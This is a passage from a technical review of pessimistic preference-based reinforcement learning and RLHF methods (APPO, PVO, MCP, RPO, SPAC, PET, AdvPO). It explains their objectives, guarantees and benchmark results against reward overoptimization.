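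On the dial and the button behind a wall, APPO also did better than IQL trained on the true rewards (75.4% and 56.3%). A better reward model can't explain this, so some of APPO's advantage there must come from how it trains the critic and policy. Kang and Oh didn't include a comparison with ATAC on the same frozen reward, which would have shown how much the changing reward contributes.

### Dropping the game

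A year later, the same researchers reported that APPO has high variance and unstable training, and can fail even after tuning. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, propose a method (PVO) that keeps the implied reward but removes the adversary. The method defines the implied reward with the best next action instead of the policy's action:

$$\hat r_f(s,a)=f(s,a)-\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big].$$

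It then fits $f$ by minimising the squared mismatch between $\hat r_f$ and $\hat g$ over pairs of trajectories, with no term that lowers the policy's score. The policy takes the action with the highest $f$.

In theory, this needs fewer recorded trajectories, since halving the error takes four times as many instead of 16 times as many. But the data must cover the policy that each critic in the class would recommend, whereas APPO needs coverage only of the best policy. Without pessimism, only this broader coverage stops a critic from overrating actions outside the data. The practical version is more cautious than the theoretical one because it trains the policy as IQL does, by raising the probability of recorded actions with high estimated values.

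Kang and Oh tested all three methods with 500 and 1,000 comparisons. The average results were:

| Data | Frozen reward with IQL | APPO | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm tasks, data from partly trained agents | 56.3% | 55.0% | 67.6% |
| Arm tasks, mixture of expert, noisy and random data | 62.8% | 24.2% | 70.5% |
| Locomotion tasks, return | 484 | 337 | 509 |

On the first kind of data, APPO's scores are reused from 2025, but the frozen-reward baseline rose from 50.0% to 56.3% in new runs that tried two values for one of IQL's settings, eliminating APPO's average lead over it. APPO still beat PVO on the task with the button behind a wall, by 64.3% to 39.4% with 500 comparisons and 63.0% to 48.2% with 1,000.

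The results on mixed data are the strongest evidence against APPO. In 2025, Kang and Oh tested two tasks on such data, and APPO matched or beat the frozen reward. The 2026 tests covered eight tasks, and APPO beat the frozen reward only on the dial task. On the task of pressing a button from above, one of APPO's best with the other data, it succeeded 3.2% of the time with 500 comparisons, against 59.8% for the frozen reward, and 14.4% of the time with 1,000, against 78.2%.

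The reported results are better evidence that APPO is unreliable across tasks than that it varies widely between runs. On the first kind of data, the standard deviation between runs averages 11.0 points for APPO, 9.4 for PVO and 8.4 for the frozen reward. On the mixed data, APPO's average of 8.4 is lower than PVO's 9.9, partly because APPO failed consistently on several tasks.

The game may not be solely responsible. APPO's critics learned only ten times as fast as its policy, while ATAC and MAHALO used a ratio of 1,000 to help the critic keep up. Kang and Oh also prove a guarantee for a version of APPO with the squared mismatch, but don't test it in their experiments. They found that fitting differences between trajectories, instead of the ordinary error at each step, improved three methods that have no adversary, including IQL. This part of APPO therefore seems useful without the game.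 They suspect that fitting differences spreads reward errors over a whole trajectory, while ordinary training passes them from one step's value to the next.

### Dropping the critic

*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) keeps the adversarial training but doesn't use a value critic. Its method, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), trains a reward model and a transition model to make the policy look worse than the data. It uses APPO's penalty for the reward and a similar one for the transitions. It then improves the policy by planning inside these models.

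Wang and Zhou object that APPO needs either known dynamics or a critic class that contains the right value functions. Only APPO-rollout needs known dynamics, since the main algorithm learns them. APPO's theorem does assume such a critic class, and MCP avoids this assumption. Wang and Zhou also claim that a critic which smooths over gaps in the data can't guarantee a near-optimal policy under partial coverage. But APPO's theorem gives such a guarantee if its assumptions hold, and they credit it with one in their own comparison of methods. They further object that the theorem covers only finite classes, but Kang and Oh note in the 2025 paper that a standard argument extends it to infinite ones.

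In MCP's bound, halving the error takes four times as much data, but the bound also includes a factor for how far the policies produced during training stray from the data. This factor can be infinite if one of those policies reaches a part of the environment that the data don't cover and where the transition model is wrong. APPO's bound has no such factor, so MCP's theoretical advantage depends on which policies training produces.

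The experimental results are similarly mixed. MCP had a higher success rate than APPO in 11 of the 16 comparisons on the first kind of data, and a better average rank (2.25 against 2.81). But its average success rate was lower (51.2% against 55.0%), mainly because it reached only 38.7% and 48.4% on the dial, where APPO reached about 81%. MCP's results are averages over three runs, and APPO's are the published ones.

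Wang and Zhou also replaced MCP's planner with a value-based version on the lever task. Performance improved at first and then degraded, while the full method learned quickly and did clearly better. This suggests that combining learned values with adversarial models can cause instability, although the evidence is three runs on one task. PVO uses an implied reward without an adversary, and MCP uses an adversary without a critic, so neither the merged function nor the game looks unworkable by itself.

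### What merging keeps and what it loses

Merging the reward and the critic keeps the main benefit of coupling them. Any change to APPO's critic immediately changes the implied reward, whereas MAHALO's separate reward model can lag behind its critic. The lower bound on true improvement also still holds if $\hat g$ is accurate on the recorded trajectories.

The merged reward is less constrained than a separate reward model. If every true reward lies between 0 and 1 and a task has 25 steps, the critic's values lie between 0 and 25, so the implied reward of a single step can be anywhere from −25 to 25. Kang and Oh's proof doesn't require this implied reward to belong to the reward class. The extra freedom lets the follower be more pessimistic, but it makes coverage harder to satisfy if coverage is measured by reward errors. Kang and Oh later acknowledged that APPO implicitly uses a slightly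 stronger definition of coverage than FREEHAND. In the earlier example of a robot whose reward is proportional to its speed, labels at speed 1 also determine the reward at speed 2. APPO's follower could still give a low reward to running at speed 2 if the data contained no running.

Freezing $\hat g$ causes the more serious loss. MAHALO lets the reward fall on recorded transitions that have no labels. APPO instead penalises any departure from $\hat g$ on all recorded trajectories, including those that no judge compared. A thousand comparisons of 25-step segments include at most 50,000 transitions, while the arm datasets contain between 300,000 and 2.4 million. If $\hat g$ overrates some recorded behaviour that was never compared, the penalty keeps the implied reward close to that overestimate. APPO is therefore pessimistic mainly about behaviour missing from the recordings, and gives less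 protection on recorded behaviour that has no labels.

The theorem allows for this by assuming enough comparisons to make $\hat g$ accurate on the recorded distribution, but 500 or 1,000 may be too few. FREEHAND avoids the problem because it keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons, and Ren and Xie's separate reward model is also constrained only by the comparisons and the Bellman error. Their analysis is theoretical, however, and no experiment in these papers compares a separate reward model with a merged one under the same pessimistic objective.

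## Language models whose policy encodes the reward

APPO merges the reward model with the critic. Methods for language models can merge both with the policy, so a developer trains a single network. Two such methods from 2024, RPO and SPAC, start from a game like MAHALO's, in which an adversary chooses a reward that gives the policy a low score. RPO's loss is a standard preference loss plus an ordinary supervised loss, so it is unclear how much of its benefit comes from the adversary.

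### Why one function is enough

When a whole response counts as one action, nothing follows the response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the next-step term in the Bellman equation is zero and $Q^\pi(x,y) = R(x,y)$ for every policy. A critic that satisfies the equation therefore equals the reward model. MAHALO's Bellman penalty is then zero, and the follower's objective reduces to the policy's advantage over the data plus the error on the labels. The follower can lower the reward directly instead of through the Bellman error.

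If each token counts as an action, as in BSPO, other tokens follow it and the two functions differ again. They also differ when a model works through a task in many steps and the environment responds to each one.

### The KL penalty and direct preference optimization

Preference training usually starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Developers penalise the policy for moving away from it, normally with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

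$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

For a reward function $g$, the policy that maximises $J_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is

$$\pi_g(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(g(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_g(x)},$$

where $Z_g(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In this section $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, not of the Bellman error. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times more likely relative to it.

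Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$g(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_g(x).$$

The policy therefore determines the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the preference loss. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

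$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One round of training on recorded comparisons replaces both the fitting of a reward model and the reinforcement learning.

DPO is not pessimistic, because it treats the best-fitting reward as correct. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with DPO and found that their win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version of the model.

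The KL penalty alone may be too weak to prevent this. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute the weakness to the penalty growing only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a response that the reference model gives 0.001. That response adds $0.5 \times \log 500 \approx 3.1$ to the divergence, so with $\beta = 0.01$ it adds only about 0.03 to the penalty, and a small overestimate of its reward outweighs that. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty on the average ratio. The same response adds $0.5 \times 500 = 250$ to that average, which adds 2.5 to the penalty.

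### From an adversarial reward to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty and add an adversarial reward. Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), starts from

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\Big\{\eta\big[J_g(\pi) - J_g(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal L(g)\Big\}.$$

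Here $\mathcal L(g)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the developer chooses. The reward function has to fit the comparisons and, within that limit, gives the policy a low return relative to the baseline. As in FREEHAND, the objective subtracts the baseline's return because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

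Three steps let Liu and colleagues avoid searching for each policy's worst reward function:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward function moves first and the policy responds.
2. Replace the policy with its best response, $\pi_g$. The largest value of $J_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\beta\log Z_g(x)$, so the objective becomes $\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\beta\log Z_g(x) - g(x,y_0)\big] + \mathcal L(g)$, where $y_0$ is a response from the baseline.
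3. Write $g$ in terms of $\pi_g$. The two $\log Z_g$ terms cancel, and $\mathcal L(g)$ becomes the DPO loss.

Dropping a constant leaves

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline. DPO already computes the probabilities of these responses, so RPO requires almost no extra computation.

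The adversary's effect is still visible in the gradient. For a prompt $x$, the derivative of the first part of the step 2 objective with respect to $g(x,y)$ is $\eta\,[\pi_g(y\mid x) - \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)]$. Minimising this part therefore lowers the reward of responses that the policy gives more often than the baseline does, and raises the reward of those it gives less often. MAHALO's follower does the same with actions.

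### One comparison in numbers

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison prefers A to B. The table uses this example with $\beta = 1$ and compares the reference model with two policies that DPO could produce:

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
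|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Probability of B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Supervised loss on A | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.211 |
| True expected reward | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.855 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Which one training reaches depends on how the network generalises. Policy 1 has a much lower DPO loss than the reference model, but its true reward is also lower because it has moved probability from B to C, which does not appear in any comparison.

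With $\eta\beta = 0.1$, the RPO loss is 0.185 for policy 1 and 0.126 for policy 2. Policy 1 makes C five times as likely as the reference model does and leaves A unchanged, so C's implied reward is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ above A's. Under policy 2, C's implied reward is about 0.6 below A's. Both reward functions fit the comparison equally well, and the supervised term is pessimistic because it favours the one that gives the unlabelled response a lower reward.

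If training continues, RPO moves towards always choosing A, since that reduces both parts of the loss. *Pessimistic DPO*, from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), would stop earlier because it in effect uses the reference model as the baseline. Its extra term therefore also penalises the policy for making the reference model's other responses less likely. For a single comparison, Pessimistic DPO's loss has a finite optimum, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

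### When the swap is valid

Moving second in a game like this is an advantage, so swapping the order can change the result. Liu and colleagues justify the swap with Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem, which requires the class of reward functions to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the objective to be convex-like. Convex-like means that for any two reward functions and any weighting of them, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs, whatever the policy. A class that contains every weighted average of its members, such as a class of linear reward models, satisfies the second condition. The policy class must include every policy that uses only responses the reference model can produce. The KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so the policy found after the swap also solves the original problem.

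Averaging two neural networks' outputs usually gives a function that no network of the same size computes exactly, so the condition can fail for language models. Huang and colleagues give an example of what can then go wrong. In a simplified version, a safe response has a reward of 0.5, and two others, U and V, don't appear in the data. The class contains only two reward functions. The true one gives U a reward of 1 and V a reward of 0, and the false one does the reverse.

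Without the KL penalty, a policy that always chooses V has a worst case of 0 in the original order, while the safe response earns 0.5 under both functions, so the learner has no reason to choose V. After the swap, the reward function is chosen first, and the two functions tie because the best policy for each scores 1. If the learner picks the false function, the policy chooses V and earns 0 under the true one. Adding the average of the two functions as a third candidate would fix this, because the best policy scores only 0.5 under the average, so the minimum would select the average.

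In the full example, Huang and colleagues prove that at small $\beta$ the swapped method loses at least a fixed amount of reward with probability at least 6%, however many comparisons there are. At larger $\beta$ the loss shrinks no faster than one over the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Both results depend on resolving the tie unfavourably. A large network could probably represent something close to the average function in a case this simple, so the example is better evidence of a gap in the theory than of a failure in practice.

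Where the swap is valid and the class contains the true reward, Liu and colleagues bound the loss relative to a policy $\pi$, with high probability, by

$$\frac{\kappa^2C^2\eta}{8} + \frac{3k}{\eta M} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$M$ is again the number of comparisons, $k$ the size of the reward class and $\kappa$ the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. $C$ measures how much larger errors in reward differences can be when comparing $\pi$ with the baseline than on the data. The first term comes from pessimism and the second from noise. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, the whole bound shrinks at that rate. Kang and Oh avoided a likelihood penalty like $\mathcal L(g)$ in APPO because it is weak near its minimum. RPO can use one because $\eta$ shrinks as the data grow, which strengthens the penalty relative to the pessimism.

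RPO also keeps part of ATAC's protection against a badly chosen weight. With unlimited data and any positive $\eta$, the true return of RPO's policy is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ below the baseline's, by the argument from the earlier sections. This margin is zero if the baseline is the reference model.

### Keeping the leader and the follower

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, avoid the swap. Their method, SPAC, leaves the policy as the leader and alternates between the two players as PSPI does. In round $t$, the critic $f_t$ minimises

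$$\mathbb E\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal L(f),$$

where the current policy $\pi_t$ generates $y$, and $y'$ comes from the dataset. The policy then takes PSPI's exponential step, which makes $\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\exp(f_t(x,y)/\tau)$. A language model cannot compute this update exactly, because it would have to rescale the probabilities of all possible responses.

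The identity behind DPO solves this problem too. The update implies that $f_t(x,y)$ equals $\tau\log[\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)]$ plus a constant for each prompt. Write $\rho_\pi(y)$ for $\tau\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)]$. Substituting it for the critic gives one loss for the next policy:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[\rho_\pi(y) - \rho_\pi(y')\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\rho_\pi(y^+) - \rho_\pi(y^-)\big)\big].$$

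The first term lowers the probability of responses that the policy has just generated and raises the probability of recorded ones. The second term is a DPO loss with the previous policy as the reference. With a very large $\lambda$ and a single round, SPAC becomes DPO. When $\lambda$ is zero, it becomes an imitation method much like self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses.

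The first term can fall without limit as the probability of a generated response approaches zero. The theory prevents this by assuming that the critic is bounded. In practice, Ji and colleagues replace the term with

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac12\rho_\pi(y^+) + \tfrac12\rho_\pi(y^-) - \rho_\pi(y)\Big),$$

which treats the recorded pair as the winner of a comparison with the generated response. The pressure on the generated response now fades as the recorded pair pulls ahead. At a margin of 0 it is half as strong as in the original term, and at a margin of 3 it is about a twentieth as strong.

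The two methods differ in these ways:

| | RPO | SPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Order of play | The reward function moves first | The policy moves first |
| Policy's anchor | A fixed reference model | The policy from the previous round |
| Responses needed | Recorded ones | Recorded ones and new ones each round |
| Output in theory | One policy | A random mixture of all rounds' policies |

At the start of a SPAC round, SPAC's loss has the same average effect as RPO's supervised term if both methods use the same recorded responses. Pushing down the probability of the policy's own responses has no effect on average at that point, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so only the pull towards the recorded responses remains. The two losses diverge only as the policy moves away from where the round began, or when a few generated responses represent the policy poorly.

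SPAC's theorem bounds the loss relative to the best policy by terms that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$ and $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The data must cover the best policy but need not cover others. Huang and colleagues object that the method needs roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$, or about 100 rounds for an accuracy of 0.1. They also object to the realizability assumption, which requires that for every policy in the class, the class also contains a second policy whose log-probability ratio to the first reproduces the true reward.

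### The 2024 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, each with and without the supervised term. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from other language models, and the Gemma model on a smaller mixture. GPT-4 judged the results. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates against a version of GPT-4 on 805 questions, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

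| | Mistral: RPO | Mistral: DPO | Gemma: RPO | Gemma: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate on held-out prompts | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 23.28% | 21.15% | 15.51% | 15.36% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 21.01% | 17.27% | 13.85% | 13.69% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |

All the differences favour RPO, but most are small. The head-to-head comparisons used 150 prompts each, so their standard error is about 4 points and neither lead is conclusive on its own. On a set of school mathematics problems, a variant with a length-averaged supervised term scored 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO.

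Liu and colleagues also found that the preferred responses stayed more likely under RPO than under DPO, which they take as evidence of less overoptimization. But RPO's supervised term directly raises those probabilities, so they would stay higher even if the policy exploited reward errors just as much.

Ji and colleagues started from the same Mistral model and ran three rounds of SPAC on UltraFeedback, with a third of the prompts in each. They report only average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, not win rates. SPAC reached 64.5, compared with 60.1 for the starting model and 62.0 for DPO. SPIN peaked at 62.7 after its first round and fell to 60.6 by its third, while SPAC improved in every round. About 40% of SPAC's lead over DPO came from one test, TruthfulQA. Ji and colleagues used a single random seed.

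These results test SPAC's theory only loosely, because the theory requires $\lambda$ to grow with the square root of the number of comparisons and the experiments set it to 1. Unlike DPO, SPAC also trains on newly generated responses, so its lead over DPO may come from those responses rather than from the adversary. SPIN uses such responses too, but it ignores the rejected responses in the dataset.

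### Comparisons from 2026

Later papers use DPO with a supervised term as a baseline, and it does less well. Yuan, Yu and colleagues added the term to DPO on Llama-3-8B in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) and tried five weights. The best weight raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the uncorrected score unchanged at 21.9%. They chose that weight by its AlpacaEval score, so even this small gain may be partly luck.

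Their own method, HyPO, scored 28.8% and 28.5% without any adversary. It corrects a different weakness of DPO, whose training signal for a comparison fades once the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference model did, even if the policy still ranks it below the rejected one. Suppose the log-probability margin of the preferred response over the rejected one is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the policy. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's training signal is 12% of its maximum. HyPO replaces the negative reference margin with zero, which keeps the signal at 73%.

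Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, is pessimistic in another way. It trains several versions of a model with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all the versions consider likely. The win rates against the starting model, each at the method's best epoch, were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
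| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is clear on both models, with standard errors of at most 1.6 points. Barla and colleagues attribute the lead to UltraFeedback's responses having been written by other models, which they argue voids the guarantees of the other two methods. This argument is doubtful for RPO, because its theorem allows the data to come from another distribution, and its supervised term needs only sample responses from the baseline, which the preferred responses provide. Barla and colleagues did not test SPAC, which they describe as more demanding than DPO because it generates responses repeatedly. Like the 2024 experiments, these used models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

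### Is an adversary at work?

A supervised term could help for reasons unrelated to the adversarial argument. DPO constrains only the gap between two responses, so the probability of both can fall, and training on the preferred response stops this. Stronger models, including GPT-4, also wrote many of UltraFeedback's responses, and a 7-billion-parameter model can improve by copying them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier methods combined preference training with a supervised term without an adversarial justification. Yuan and colleagues describe the term simply as a regulariser that keeps preferred responses likely.

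Better scores can't show which explanation is correct, because both lead to the same loss. The gradient that lowers the reward of overused responses is also the gradient of any supervised loss on a model whose probabilities sum to 1. The adversarial derivation still provides a guarantee under stated conditions and a reason to expect protection against responses like C, but it doesn't show that this protection caused the measured gains.

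Changing the baseline would separate the explanations better. The theory allows any baseline that the data cover, including the starting model's own responses. The model already produces those responses, so a gain from using them would be hard to explain as imitation of better answers, though it could still come from keeping the policy close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues mention this baseline but ran their experiments only with preferred responses. Another test would be to check whether the supervised term helps most on prompts where the comparisons leave many plausible responses unlabelled, as pessimism predicts.

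The choice of baseline also matters when the labels are biased. If judges favoured flattery, the preferred responses would contain more of it, and RPO's supervised term would train the model to copy those responses.

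## Language models with a separate pessimistic reward model

RPO and SPAC leave the developer without a separate reward model to inspect or reuse, because the policy encodes the reward. Other methods keep the reward model separate and build the pessimism into it. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an ordinary reward model to make it pessimistic, then train the final policy on it. They claim that the policy can maximise this reward without any KL penalty.

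### How PET fine-tunes the reward

Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), adds a step to the usual sequence:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Fine-tune the reward model to give low scores to the responses that rejection sampling selects under it, while still fitting the comparisons.
3. Freeze the reward model and train a policy to maximise its output.

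Rejection sampling, also called best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ responses to a prompt from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Write $\pi_{g,n}$ for the policy that results from selecting with the reward model $g$. Step 2 solves

$$\min_g\big[J_g(\pi_{g,n}) - J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal L(g)\big],$$

where $\mathcal L(g)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. As in RPO, the objective subtracts the return of a reference policy.

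This objective comes from a game in which $g$ is chosen first and the policy then maximizes reward under $g$. Finding that policy would normally take a full reinforcement learning run after every change to $g$. Xu and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rejection-sampling policies with the same base policy and the same $n$. The best of these policies picks the response with the highest reward under $g$ from each set of $n$, which requires only sampling. The gradient is also simple, because a small change in $g$ can alter which response is picked only when two responses have nearly equal rewards, and swapping those two barely changes the objective.

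In each training step, PET takes a batch of prompts. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses and selects the highest-scoring one. The gradient lowers the reward of the selected response, raises the reward of a response from the reference policy and keeps the reward model fitted closely to the comparisons. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10.

The order of play makes PET's reward safer to freeze than MAHALO's. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, and the comparisons don't show which is better. Let $d$ be B's reward minus A's. A policy that always gives the response with the higher reward gains $|d|/2$ over the reference, so PET sets $d$ to zero. A new policy then gains nothing by choosing B more often, whereas MAHALO's frozen reward can give B the highest possible reward.

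PET's reward also doesn't penalize the new policy for shifting towards B. If B is much worse than A, this shift lowers the true reward while the predicted reward stays the same. A KL penalty would keep the policy at the reference mixture, so the penalty can be useful even when the reward is pessimistic.

### What the theorem covers

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards between $-R$ and $R$, assuming that the reward class contains the true reward. It compares PET's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other rejection-sampling policy $\pi$ that uses the same base policy and $n$. With high probability,

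$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6k}{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ the size of the reward class and $C$ a coverage coefficient like RPO's. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ grows rapidly with the range of rewards, as $\kappa$ does in FREEHAND's bound.

RPO's bound has an extra term for the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues cite its absence here as a reason to think that the penalty makes methods too cautious. But even without a penalty, rejection sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as the base policy does, so its KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log n$, or about 4.2 for $n = 64$. The theorem doesn't cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, which have no such limit.

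The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. It treats the fitted reward as the worst case for $\hat\pi$, but PET finds the reward under which the best reply gains least. Apart from ties like the one between A and B, the two rewards are the same under the condition that RPO needs for its swap. Neural networks may not satisfy that condition.

### Training without a KL penalty

The main experiment trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Every policy and reward model was a version of Pythia-1B, a small language model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each summary with one written by a person, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. Xu and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

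| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on PET's reward still gave a good policy. This is strong evidence that PET can replace a KL penalty, but only weak evidence that it works better than one. Averaged over two training runs, PET without the penalty won 41.4% of comparisons, and the ordinary reward with the penalty won 40.5%. When the judge compared their summaries directly, it preferred PET's 57.2% of the time. Against DPO, PET won 51.2% of comparisons.

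The divergence of 114 is far above the limit of about 4.2 for the policies PET trained the reward against, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the base and reference policies are the same model sampled at different temperatures. The pessimism must therefore have generalised well beyond the responses used in fine-tuning, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

Policies trained on reward models that resist exploitation don't always diverge far from the reference model. Tamber and colleagues found that policies trained on their adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained on an ordinary one, and produced responses that an automated judge preferred.

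In a second task, the model continued a film review so that it sounded positive. The language model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results, so here the score was the true reward. In the main run, PET scored 98.3 and DPO scored 95.0, a lead that Xu and colleagues describe as significant. But PET averaged 96.1 over two runs, so its second run scored about 93.9, below DPO's average of 95.0.

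Xu and colleagues also used rejection sampling for the final policy, with the same task of summarising posts. The win rates for different numbers of responses per prompt were:

| Reward model | 16 responses | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |

PET was better throughout, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6. The ordinary reward's win rate rose as $n$ grew, when it should have fallen if selection were increasingly exploiting that reward. PET may simply have ranked typical summaries better. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, suggests a possible reason: the ordinary reward model favoured long responses, and PET removed most of that bias.

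### A worst case in the last layer

PET adjusts a whole reward network by gradient descent. AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), an earlier method, considers only changes to the network's last layer, where a formula gives the worst case exactly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the reward as $w^\top e(x,y)$. The embedding $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and $w$ is that layer's weights. The embeddings stay fixed, and the adversary picks weights from a confidence region around the fitted weights $\hat w$:

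$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|w-\hat w\|_\Sigma\le b}\big[J_w(\pi)-J_w(\pi_{\text{base}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ stands for a set of acceptable responses, which may come from people or from the starting model. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which embeddings occur in the comparison data, and $\|u\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$. The region is therefore narrow in directions where the data vary a lot and wide where they vary little. If $v$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the baseline's, the inner minimum is

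$$\hat w^\top v - b\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Suppose there are two features, $\Sigma$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $b = 0.5$. If a policy's average differs from the baseline's by 1 in the first feature, the penalty is 0.05. The same difference in the second feature, which varies less in the data, gives a penalty of 0.5.

Deviations in opposite directions cancel. If half the responses are 1 above the baseline in the second feature and half are 1 below, then $v = 0$ and there is no penalty. An error in that feature's weight would overrate one half exactly as much as it underrated the other. Penalising the responses separately would give each a penalty of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that in general their objective is less conservative than separate penalties.

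AdvPO can't correct errors in the embeddings. If the network gives a good response and a bad one the same embedding, they get the same score whatever the weights are. The supporting theory assumes an infinitely wide network, for which the true reward is close to a linear function of the embeddings.

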